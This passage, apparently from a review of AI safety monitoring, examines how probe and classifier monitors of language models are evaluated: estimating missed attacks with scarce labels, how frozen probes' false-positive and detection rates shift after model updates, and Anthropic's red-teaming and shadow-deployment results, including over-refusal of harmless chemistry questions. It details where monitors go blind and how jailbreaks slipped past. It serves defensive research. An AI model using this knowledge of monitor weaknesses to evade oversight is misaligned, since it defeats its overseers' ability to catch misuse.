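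Agreement between probes has the same weakness, because two probes that each flag 0.05% of traffic agree on at least 99.9% of it, even if they catch entirely different attacks. A developer could avoid the problem by applying these methods only to harmful conversations, but finding those conversations requires labels the developer doesn't have.

Some newer methods estimate the detection rate itself. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) explains the basic calculation. It requires calibrated probabilities, meaning, for example, that about 1% of inputs given a 1% probability of harm are harmful. Summing the probabilities over flagged inputs gives the expected number of detections, and summing them over unflagged inputs gives the expected number of misses.

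Suppose 500 flagged conversations have an average probability of 1.2%, and 999,500 unflagged ones have an average of 0.0004%. We would expect 6 detections and 4 misses, for an estimated detection rate of 60%. If the true average for the unflagged conversations were 0.0014%, the expected misses would rise to 14 and the detection rate would fall to 30%. The two averages for unflagged conversations differ by only one conversation in 100,000, which is far too small a difference to measure with an ordinary calibration set.

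In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) calibrate each class separately, which lets them estimate detection rates and AUROC as well as accuracy. Classifiers trained mostly on one class tend to be overconfident about it and underconfident about the rare one, so a single correction for both leaves large errors in the rare class. On real-world classification tasks, separate calibration reduced the estimation error by 43% compared with the best earlier methods. The study mainly covered changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner. Unlike a new scanner, an attacker may change the inputs deliberately to fool the classifier, and the calibration for the harmful class would still come from old attacks.

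*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) estimates whole ROC curves for a shifted population, given an assumption about how the population has changed. In its simulations, the corrected AUROC was accurate and the uncorrected one was badly biased. The correction can be very useful if the developer has good reason to believe the assumption, but they can't confirm it from the unlabelled data alone.

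### What a small labelling budget adds

Reviewers can start by labelling the flagged conversations. If they read all 500 in the earlier example and find 6 harmful ones, the false-positive rate is 494 in about a million, or 0.0494%. They still can't calculate the detection rate without knowing how many harmful conversations the monitor missed among the other 999,500.

Random sampling is a slow way to estimate how many harmful conversations the monitor misses. If reviewers label 1,000 unflagged conversations and find none harmful, the harmful share of all unflagged conversations could still be as high as 0.3% with 95% confidence, or about 3,000 misses. The detection rate could then be anywhere from 0.2% to 100%. To show that there are at most about ten misses, reviewers would have to label about 300,000 unflagged conversations and find none harmful.

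Methods that combine a few labels with many unlabelled examples are also limited by the shortage of harmful examples. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) estimates accuracy and AUROC from 20 to 100 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no harmful ones. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) provides similar estimators for the detection and false-positive rates, including under covariate shift, but these also require labelled harmful examples.

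Developers can estimate how many harmful conversations a monitor misses more precisely, on the same labelling budget, by using stratified sampling, which *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends for online platforms. A classifier sorts the unflagged conversations into groups by score, and reviewers label a random sample from each group. The developer then multiplies each group's harmful share by its size and adds the results. Because people decide the labels, a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

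Suppose a second classifier picks out the 2,000 most suspicious unflagged conversations, and reviewers label 500 of those and 500 of the remaining 997,500. They find two harmful conversations in the suspicious group and none in the other. This gives an estimate of 8 misses and a detection rate of 6/14, or 43%. But the larger group could contain up to about 6,000 harmful conversations. If the reviewers had found one there, it would have counted as 1,995 misses, and the estimated detection rate would have been 0.3%.

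Importance sampling works similarly, but gives each conversation its own probability of selection. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines the two methods. On a handwritten-digit dataset where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, estimates from 100 labels chosen this way had about a ninth of the mean squared error of estimates from 100 random labels. The gain was smaller on other datasets, and with 50 labels on a breast cancer dataset the mean squared error fell by only about 40%. The method can lose its advantage when the scores used to choose the sample predict the classifier's errors poorly.

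Monitors may well have that problem. If an attack's wording leads both the probe and the second classifier to score it as harmless with high confidence, the attack ends up in the large group that reviewers barely sample. The lowest error rate in the Amazon study was 0.44%, about a thousand times the 4 misses per million in the earlier example. Labelling everything with a stronger language model would remove the sampling problem, but any harmful conversation that this model also missed would count as benign.

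## Frozen probes after the underlying model is updated

A labelled sample of traffic shows how a monitor performs on the current model, but the developer may later fine-tune or replace that model. The new version computes different activations for the same prompts, so if the developer keeps the old probe and threshold, the monitor's false-positive and false-negative rates can change even if the traffic stays the same.

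### How an update changes the scores

In a toy model with only two activations per prompt, a probe uses the first activation as its score. Benign prompts average (0, 0), harmful ones average (3, 0), and each activation has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1% and detects 75% of harmful prompts. If an update adds 5 to every prompt's second activation, no score changes, although the activations look very different. If the update instead rotates the harmful prompts' average by 30 degrees, to (2.6, 1.5), the two groups' scores move closer together and the detection rate falls to 61%. If it instead adds 1 to every prompt's first activation, AUROC stays at 0.983 but the false-positive rate rises to 9%.

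Language models have thousands of activations at each layer, so a change in a random direction is almost perpendicular to any one probe's weights and barely affects its scores. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models, which have only learned to predict text. Tsatsos then ran each probe unchanged on two successors of its base model, one a chat version and the other a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 examples. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

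Rotation alone should have left the probes with 82% to 86% of the separation (d′) available in the reasoning models. They kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect their scores. A developer therefore can't tell from the size of the rotation how much separation a probe has lost.

Tsatsos concludes from the AUROCs that such probes are reusable, but their thresholds transferred less well. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

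### Which updates reduce AUROC

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) compared two common ways of changing a deployed model. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, so the model takes fewer computing resources to run, and should leave its behaviour nearly the same. Fine-tuning trains the model further to change its behaviour. Duan used three fine-tuning methods: LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of additional weights; merged LoRA, which adds those weights to the original ones; and QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantised model.

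Duan trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting high-stakes situations, detecting personal information, and telling unsafe XSTest prompts from safe ones that resemble them. A test cell is one combination of model, task, update, layer and training sample. With 12 updates, six layers and five samples, the full grid has 2,880 cells. Duan completed only 2,520 because some quantised versions of Gemma weren't publicly available.

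| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Activation-aware quantisation | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

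About 2% of all quantised cells had a large drop, compared with 43% to 54% of fine-tuned cells. The 1,680 fine-tuned cells come from only eight fine-tuning runs, four on each model, so different fine-tuning data could give quite different percentages.

The probe's task mattered nearly as much as the type of update. Across all updates, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for the XSTest task. The rate for personal information may be highest partly because one of the three LoRA runs on each model trained it to remove personal information from text, which could have changed the activations that the probe used.

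The updated models usually still contained the information the probes needed. New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations in 42 cells recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

Small drops in AUROC came with larger drops in detection. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.024, while median detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. For high-stakes situations, the figures were 0.014 and 12 points. The equal-variance formula predicts falls of about 10 and 13 points from these AUROCs. The measured figures are noisy because the test sets had at most about 150 benign prompts, so a 1% rate allows only one false positive. They were also measured using a new threshold chosen for the updated model rather than the old threshold.

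### Forecasting the drop before testing the update

Duan then tried to predict the change in AUROC using only information available before testing the probe on the updated model. The predictors were standard machine-learning methods, such as random forests, and used four groups of features. The table shows how the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes rose as Duan added each group.

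| Features added | Examples | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Model, monitoring task, type of update, layer | 0.669 |
| Original test results | AUROC, detection at fixed false-positive rates, calibration error | 0.678 |
| Derived warning signs | Margin above the minimum AUROC, combinations of update and task | 0.681 |
| Activation geometry | Distance between the classes' averages, spread within each class, size of the probe's weights | 0.703 |

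Adding the probe's original test results raised the correlation achieved with metadata alone by only 0.009, and adding the geometry of its activations raised it by 0.022. A developer who knows what the probe detects and how the model will change already has most of the information used in this forecast. A high AUROC on the old model adds little information about how well the probe will work after the update.

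Because metadata is so informative, Duan compared the predictors with simple lookup tables. A lookup table predicts that a cell's AUROC will change by the average amount for similar cells, such as those with the same update and layer. Duan built eight, ranging from one overall average to a separate average for every combination of update, layer, task and model. If a combination was new, the table used the average for a broader group. Duan tested the forecasts by holding out one update, family of updates, task or model at a time.

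| Left out of the training data | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.092 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | 0.136 |
| One monitoring task | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.026 |

Duan had set a gain of 0.05 as the standard for success, and the predictors met it in every case except when forecasting for a new model. That test was hard because there were only two models, so the predictors were trained on one and used to forecast for the other. A developer who has studied one model and is about to launch another is in the same situation.

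The gain for a new family of updates is probably somewhat inflated. LoRA and merged LoRA count as separate families, but they use the same fine-tuned weights and caused large drops in almost exactly the same cells. When Duan held one out, the predictor could still learn from the other. Duan also compared the best of many combinations of predictor and features with the best of only eight tables.

The forecasts are more useful for deciding which probes to test first than for estimating the probes' errors. They were off by 0.024 on average, about half of the 0.05 drop that counts as large. When Duan used the predictor to choose which 30% of cells to recheck, the rechecks found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did. Duan recommends using the predictor to choose what to recheck, not as a replacement for testing.

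### Thresholds that fail while AUROC holds

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what happens when a developer also keeps the old threshold. They used pairs of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each pair, they trained a linear probe on the older model, set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and ran the same test prompts through both models. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, which gives 18 main cells. To reduce the noise from a few extreme scores, they split the benign prompts into calibration and test sets 1,000 different ways and averaged the results.

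They count a cell as damaged if the false-positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. The table gives seven examples.

| Update | New false-positive rate ÷ old | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% | 68% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71% | 90% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
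| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% | 57% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% | 43% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last stage of fine-tuning | 1.1 | 83% | 84% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058, the largest AUROC change in any of the 18 cells. The ratio in the table is slightly higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01 because it is an average over the 1,000 divisions. Detection nearly doubled, from 40% to 79%, because the harmful prompts' scores rose too. The equal-variance formula, using only the AUROCs and false-positive rates, predicts a similar rise from 36% to 81%, so the update mainly moved the monitor to a different point on almost the same ROC curve.

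The last row shows the more dangerous failure. The monitor raised far fewer false alarms but missed 63% of harmful prompts, up from 26%. Its AUROC barely changed, so a developer tracking that metric would have seen almost no sign of the problem.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine cells, nearly all of which compare a base model with its chat version. In the other nine, which mostly compare successive chat models or stages of fine-tuning, it doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. Updates to a chat model may harm a probe less, but Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts and chose the models differently for the two groups. They mention an anonymous study from October 2026 that also found smaller threshold changes after updates to already fine-tuned models.

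Version numbers are a poor guide to how much an update will change a frozen probe's false-positive rate. Updating Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 tripled the rate, while updating Mistral's base model from v0.1 to v0.2 left it almost unchanged. Whether false positives rise or fall can also depend on the probe. Between the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 chat models, they more than doubled for a probe that averaged activations over the user's message, but fell by at least half for one that used the last position in the prompt. The two probes may also have used different layers, so pooling may not fully explain the difference.

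With thresholds set for a looser false-positive rate of 5%, six of the 18 cells counted as damaged instead of 11. We would expect this if the same shift in scores raises a low false-positive rate by a larger factor than a higher one.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral 7B with LoRA, separately on Alpaca's ordinary instructions and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety examples. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate was typically off by a factor of about 1.6 across the model's layers with Alpaca and 10 with the safety data. Training for up to 400 steps didn't increase the error. They did only one training run per dataset, but the result suggests that fine-tuning a model to make it safer can make an unchanged monitor less reliable.

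At the layer the probe used, training on the safety data moved the average benign activation in a direction nearly perpendicular to the probe's weights, at an angle of about 88 degrees. But the shift was so large that its component along those weights was still about 2.1 standard deviations, compared with −0.04 for Alpaca.

These fine-tunes reduced AUROC by a median of 0.009, compared with 0.037 for LoRA in Duan's study. Shire and Kim say they can't explain the difference. Part of it may come from probe design, since Duan's probes used the last token at six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim's averaged over the prompt at the layer that had worked best.

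### Explaining the new false-positive rate

Shire and Kim found that they could explain most of the changes using just the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. Let these be μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. Their two-moment model assumes that the update moves and stretches the distribution without changing its shape, so a benign prompt that used to score x now scores

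μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀.

The monitor flags the prompt if this is at least T, the old threshold. Rearranging gives the condition in terms of the old score:

x ≥ μ₀ + (T − μ₁) × σ₀/σ₁.

The predicted false-positive rate is the share of old benign scores that meet this condition.

For example, a monitor might have a threshold of 2.33 and benign scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an update shifts and rescales every score so that the mean becomes 0.5 and the standard deviation 1.2, the monitor will flag every prompt whose old score was at least (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2, or about 1.52. If the old scores were Gaussian, that is 6.4% of benign prompts, up from 1%. The higher mean alone would have raised the rate to 3.4%, and the wider spread alone to 2.6%. If the update had instead lowered the mean to −0.5 and the standard deviation to 0.9, the rate would have fallen to 0.08%.

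The model doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution, because it counts actual old scores. Before they had any results for the second group of updates, Shire and Kim predicted how well the model would perform on that group. The predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of 63 cells, compared with 73.0% for a version that allowed only the mean to change. Many of those cells had hardly changed, which made them easy to predict. Among the 22 that had changed more, the full model was within a factor of 1.5 in 17 and the simpler one in nine.

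This is an explanation and not a forecast, because the model uses the new scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it predicts.

### Checking a monitor before the update goes live

To turn the idea into a check, Shire and Kim measure the means and standard deviations on the stored calibration prompts and test the result on other benign prompts. They estimate the ratio of the new false-positive rate to the old one as

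G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the first example above, G is 0.064/0.01, or 6.4. The estimate assumes Gaussian tails, but because G is a ratio, the errors largely cancel if the Gaussian curve is too low by a similar factor before and after the update.

The developer needs the updated model and the stored benign prompts but no new labels or live traffic, so the check can run before anyone uses the new model. Shire and Kim compared this check with four alternatives on 156 cells from the first group of updates, covering many layers of each model. On average over the 1,000 divisions of the data, about 103 of these cells were damaged.

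| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | more than 89.8% |
| Estimated false-positive rate (G) | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored benign prompts flagged | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule, which uses criteria from Duan's benchmark, missed nearly all the damage and is the only check in the table that needs labelled harmful prompts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, here the old and new benign scores. A change among low scores can therefore trigger it even if that change would never bring a prompt near the threshold, which helps explain its false alarms on almost half of the undamaged cells. Average thresholded confidence, the accuracy estimate proposed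 by Garg and colleagues, missed more than half of the damage but ranked the cells slightly better than G did, so a different cut-off might improve it.

Counting how many stored prompts the monitor now flags worked about as well as the Gaussian estimate and is easier to explain. The count was still sometimes wrong, because only about ten of 1,000 benign prompts are above a 1% threshold and many cells were close to the cut-off for damage. A developer with a much larger set of stored prompts would have good reason to prefer the direct count.

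A check on stored prompts can also miss a problem for users whose prompts are unusual. When Microsoft's Phi-3-mini became Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on Shire and Kim's calibration dataset rose to only 1.17 times its earlier value, so a check with a cut-off of 2 would normally have passed the update. But the monitor flagged XSTest's safe prompts, which sound dangerous, 2.18 times as often as before. A developer whose customers often ask about security or medicine should store and check such prompts separately.

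### Setting a new threshold

If the false-positive rate has changed, the simplest repair is to run the stored benign prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold that 1% of them reach. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts in each of the first nine cells, and the average false-positive rate on other prompts returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%. Fresh benign prompts from the same population worked equally well. The stored prompts must still represent real use and must have been protected from tampering. This method has no safety margin for sampling error, so a developer who needs a firm limit on the false-positive rate should use the stricter rule from Tong and colleagues.

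A new threshold doesn't necessarily restore detection. Before Mistral was changed from the base to the chat model, the probe detected 40% of harmful prompts. After the update, it detected 79% with the old threshold, but only because it also flagged 15% of benign prompts. With the new threshold, it detected 35%. On the second dataset, detection fell from 71% before the update to 63% with the new threshold. In the other seven cells, detection with the new threshold was close to the original rate or higher. Developers can find out which result they will get by testing the probe on labelled harmful prompts kept from the original tests, but not by testing it on benign prompts alone.

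Live traffic is a riskier basis for repairs than stored prompts. One method sets the new threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of unlabelled traffic as before. This worked in Shire and Kim's tests when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, more of the highest scores came from harmful prompts, which raised the threshold. The false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and on the main dataset the probe detected only about a fifth of harmful prompts. The problem would be much smaller for a threshold that flags 1% of traffic if only 1 prompt in 10,000 were harmful, because even five times as many harmful prompts would make up little of that 1%.

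Another repair keeps the threshold but recalculates the averages and standard deviations that the probe uses to rescale each activation. Recalculating them on the original training prompts, half of which were harmful, worked fairly well. Recalculating them on traffic that was 99% benign raised the false-positive rate to between 5 and 24 times its target. The average activation in a mostly benign sample looks less harmful, so every prompt looks more harmful relative to it.

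### Mapping new activations back to the old ones

A new threshold can't help much if the update has mixed up the harmful and benign scores. Duan's remedy, realignment, needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through both models, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. Of the 216 cells Duan tested, 105 didn't need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, meaning it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. For personal information, updates had reduced AUROC by 0.13 to 0.15 from an original 0.855, and realignment restored it to 0.853 to 0.861.

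Shire and Kim are less positive about the method. They tested two kinds of map in 27 settings each, one fitted by ridge regression and one that can only rotate or reflect the activations. AUROC stayed high throughout, but with the old threshold, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 settings with ridge regression and in 13 of 27 with the other map.

The two studies used different standards to judge realignment, so their results are compatible. Duan tested whether it restored the probe's ability to rank harmful prompts above benign ones. None of Shire and Kim's probes had lost enough AUROC to need that ability restored, so their results mainly show whether the original threshold still works after realignment. A map can fit most prompts closely and still change the scores of the highest-scoring 1%, and the false-positive rate depends on those scores.

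A developer may therefore need both realignment and a new threshold. For example, if a personal-information probe's AUROC has fallen from 0.855 to about 0.715, then under the equal-variance formula a new threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would detect only 6% of target cases, compared with 20% before the update. Realignment could recover most of that loss, but the developer should then set a new threshold on the realigned scores. If AUROC has barely changed, as in all 18 of Shire and Kim's main cells, setting a new threshold takes less work than realignment and is more reliable.

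### Rounding errors and portable probes

Activations can vary slightly even when the weights stay the same, because rounding depends on the number format and on how many requests the hardware processes together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested 768 probes for sentiment and spam under different settings. At the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of their classifications changed, and AUROC changed by at most 0.0005. During the model's reply, 2.8% of classifications changed, mostly because rounding had changed the words the model generated. Where the words differed, 12.9% of classifications changed, compared with at most 0.15% where they matched. When Shire and Kim ran the same model on two types of processor, the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3%, so numerical noise can't explain the damage they found after updates. Developers who replay conversations to check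 a monitor should still score the original text rather than regenerate the replies.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tests probes meant to survive a change of model. It describes each input by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed examples, called anchors. Any model can process the same anchors, so a probe trained on these angles can run on a model with a different number of layers or activations. After fine-tuning similar to Duan's, ordinary probes lost about 5 to 10 percentage points of AUROC, while anchored probes that used several layers lost 0.1 to 4.2. For each kind of task, anchored probes moved to entirely different models kept an average of at least 85% of their AUROC's margin above chance.

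Some results were much worse than the averages. On BeaverTails, a safety dataset, AUROC fell from 0.949 on the original model to 0.864 on other models in the development group, and to 0.575 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was outside the group. The last figure is uncertain because few of the newer models' replies were unsafe. Losses were also larger at low false-positive rates. In a related test where models judged the safety of their own replies, moving the probe to another model reduced AUROC from 0.998 to 0.890, while detection at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 99.5% to 76.0%. These tests didn't check whether a threshold set on one model works on another, so a developer who moves an anchored probe to a new model would still have to measure its false-positive rate there.

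## Anthropic's classifiers: shadow traffic, red-teaming and attackers who adapt

An update to the underlying model can change a monitor's error rates by accident, but an attacker deliberately tries to raise the miss rate. Anthropic has tested one probe-based system both on live traffic and against people paid to break it. The live traffic provides good evidence about false positives, and the attacks provide some evidence about misses, though less than one might expect from the number of attempts.

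### The probe and the classifier behind it

In the *Constitutional Classifiers++* system, the linear probe scores each exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing its reply. The classifier that scores the escalated exchanges is fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system decides whether to refuse using

combined score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

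As in Google's cascade, the larger classifier can't catch an attack that the probe doesn't pass on, so the probe's threshold has to be low enough to escalate nearly all attacks. For an earlier version with two external classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own red-teaming. At that threshold, about 10% of traffic went to the second stage.

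Training a probe that can stop a reply midway is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin identically, but only one may turn harmful later. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on the shared, harmless beginning. The researchers averaged scores over 16 tokens and weighted each position by the exponential of its average, so a position scoring 3 counts about 400 times as much as one scoring −3. Treating the beginning as harmless then adds little to the training loss, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot. Probes trained without the averaging and weighting let more attacks through.

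### What live traffic showed about false positives

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in shadow deployment, where it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Harmful requests are rare, so by the flag-rate identity, the false-positive rate on that traffic was at most about 0.05%. This is much stronger evidence than an offline test could give, because the queries came from real users of the model the probe was built for.

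Anthropic compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for its 2025 system, which used language-model classifiers and no probe. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured the 0.38% on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, where it represents about 19 extra refusals. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%. The 0.38% is also a share of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of queries. At 0.05% per query, up to 0.5% of ten-query conversations could contain a refusal.

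Most of the drop in refusals seems to have come before the probe was added. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate systems without probes refused 0.038% and 0.036%, both less than the final system. The probe's clearest benefit was reducing computation. The final system adds 3.5% as much computation as the older design did, compared with 27.8% for the two-stage system without a probe.

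These figures also allow a rare comparison between an offline forecast and live use. The researchers had set the thresholds of the older design and the first intermediate system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. For the two-stage system, they set the second classifier to flag 0.1% when used alone, so the whole system could flag no more than that. The 0.1% forecast was 1.4 to 2.8 times the live rates. In Karne's tests, monitors calibrated on WildChat made two to four times as many false positives as intended on another chat collection. A developer calibrating on WildChat might reasonably expect the live false-positive rate to be within an order of magnitude of the target, but wouldn't know whether it would be higher or lower.

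Specialists can face a much higher rate of false alarms than users overall. The 2025 classifiers flagged 1.50% of the harmless chemistry questions in MMLU, a set of exam questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Such questions are too rare in ordinary traffic to change the overall rate much, so a developer could not tell from the 0.38% that the product might be refusing about a quarter of a research chemist's questions.

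In a sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model would otherwise have answered. Larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on the difficult chemistry questions at the same level of robustness. The problem may be worse for probes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers, but they don't publish the rates.

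Shadow deployment also can't reproduce how people respond to refusals. When a live system refuses a request, a legitimate user may reword it and an attacker may try a different approach. These new queries wouldn't appear in the shadow test, and they are more likely than average to be near the threshold.

A low flag rate also doesn't show that a monitor catches most misuse. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that Claude's self-assessments, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026, revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Some traffic may not pass through a monitor at all. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes exchanges that the company's classifiers never scored. Any harmful ones would be missing from every error rate calculated from the classifiers' scores.

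### What the red-teamers found

To estimate how well the systems resist attack, Anthropic offered red-teamers up to $35,000 to get answers to eight prohibited questions about weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of details that an unguarded model had provided. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions, with answers scoring at least half as high as the unguarded model's. A universal jailbreak is an attack that works on nearly all the questions in a field.

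| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two external classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe followed by an external classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with even half as much detail as the unguarded model.

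The final system has the lowest rate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. At the rate measured for the two external classifiers, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even the comparison with the older design is uncertain. If the two were equally robust, the newer system would have had at most one of their combined 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. These calculations treat queries as independent, but one person's queries often belong to the same line of attack, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

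The four systems also guarded three different models. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the questions, changed the rewards and gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria. This probably made the red-teamers more effective, so the newer systems may be better than the table suggests. But someone who sends thousands of slightly different queries lowers the rate per query without showing that the system is harder to break.

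The discovery rate of one vulnerability in 198,000 queries is also different from the miss rate, which is the share of attacks that the system fails to catch. Many of those queries were experiments, and some that produced a harmful answer to one question wouldn't have counted as vulnerabilities. Once an attacker has found a high-risk vulnerability, they can use it repeatedly, and its success rate may be close to 100%.

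Participants in the bounty programme found no attack that worked on all eight questions against the system with two external classifiers. In a footnote, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues add that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. More than half a million queries from one group of attackers were therefore a poor guide to what another group could do. The footnote concerns the version without a probe, so it doesn't show that the final system has the same weakness.

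Automated attackers may be even more effective. In one test, Anthropic's automated red-teaming system, Anvil, found its first serious information leak with 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for human experts, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

The 2025 study's best-known results come from different systems. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The version that added only 0.38% to refusals faced automated tests instead of new human attacks. A developer who combined the two results would have assumed that one system had both the robustness and the low false-positive rate, which nobody had measured together. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug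 bounty on the earlier classifiers.

Some failures were unrelated to the classifiers' scores. During the 2025 programme, one report appeared to describe a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a software error that let text through after the classifier had flagged it. In an offline test, the same exchange would have counted as a detection.

### Whether fixed attacks forecast the results

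Testing on a fixed set of attacks takes much less work than red-teaming, because a developer can reuse the set on every new design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teamers whose attempts were not in the training data. With each classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe. That probe did better than the smaller external classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5.

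An attack success rate of 1.4% understates the classifiers' miss rate, because the model refuses or fails to answer many attacks by itself. In the 2025 study, attacks from a sample of red-team queries succeeded 14% of the time against the model alone and 0.5% of the time with both classifiers. The classifiers therefore missed about 3.6% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, about seven times the 0.5% success rate. If a developer switched to a model that refused less often, the success rate could rise even if the monitor was as good as before.

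The design that later had the best red-team result, the probe combined with the Haiku-based classifier, also let through fewer of the fixed attacks than either component alone or a combination of two external classifiers. But red-teaming found too few vulnerabilities to confirm that ranking. The researchers also used the same attacks to choose each combination's weights and to compare the combinations, and they left out anything beyond 20,000 tokens.

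Nobody could have forecast the number of vulnerabilities from the fixed attacks. If 1.4% of the 198,000 red-team queries had succeeded, there would have been about 2,800 harmful replies. But the programme counted strategies that worked across several questions, and no formula converts a number of harmful replies into a number of such strategies.

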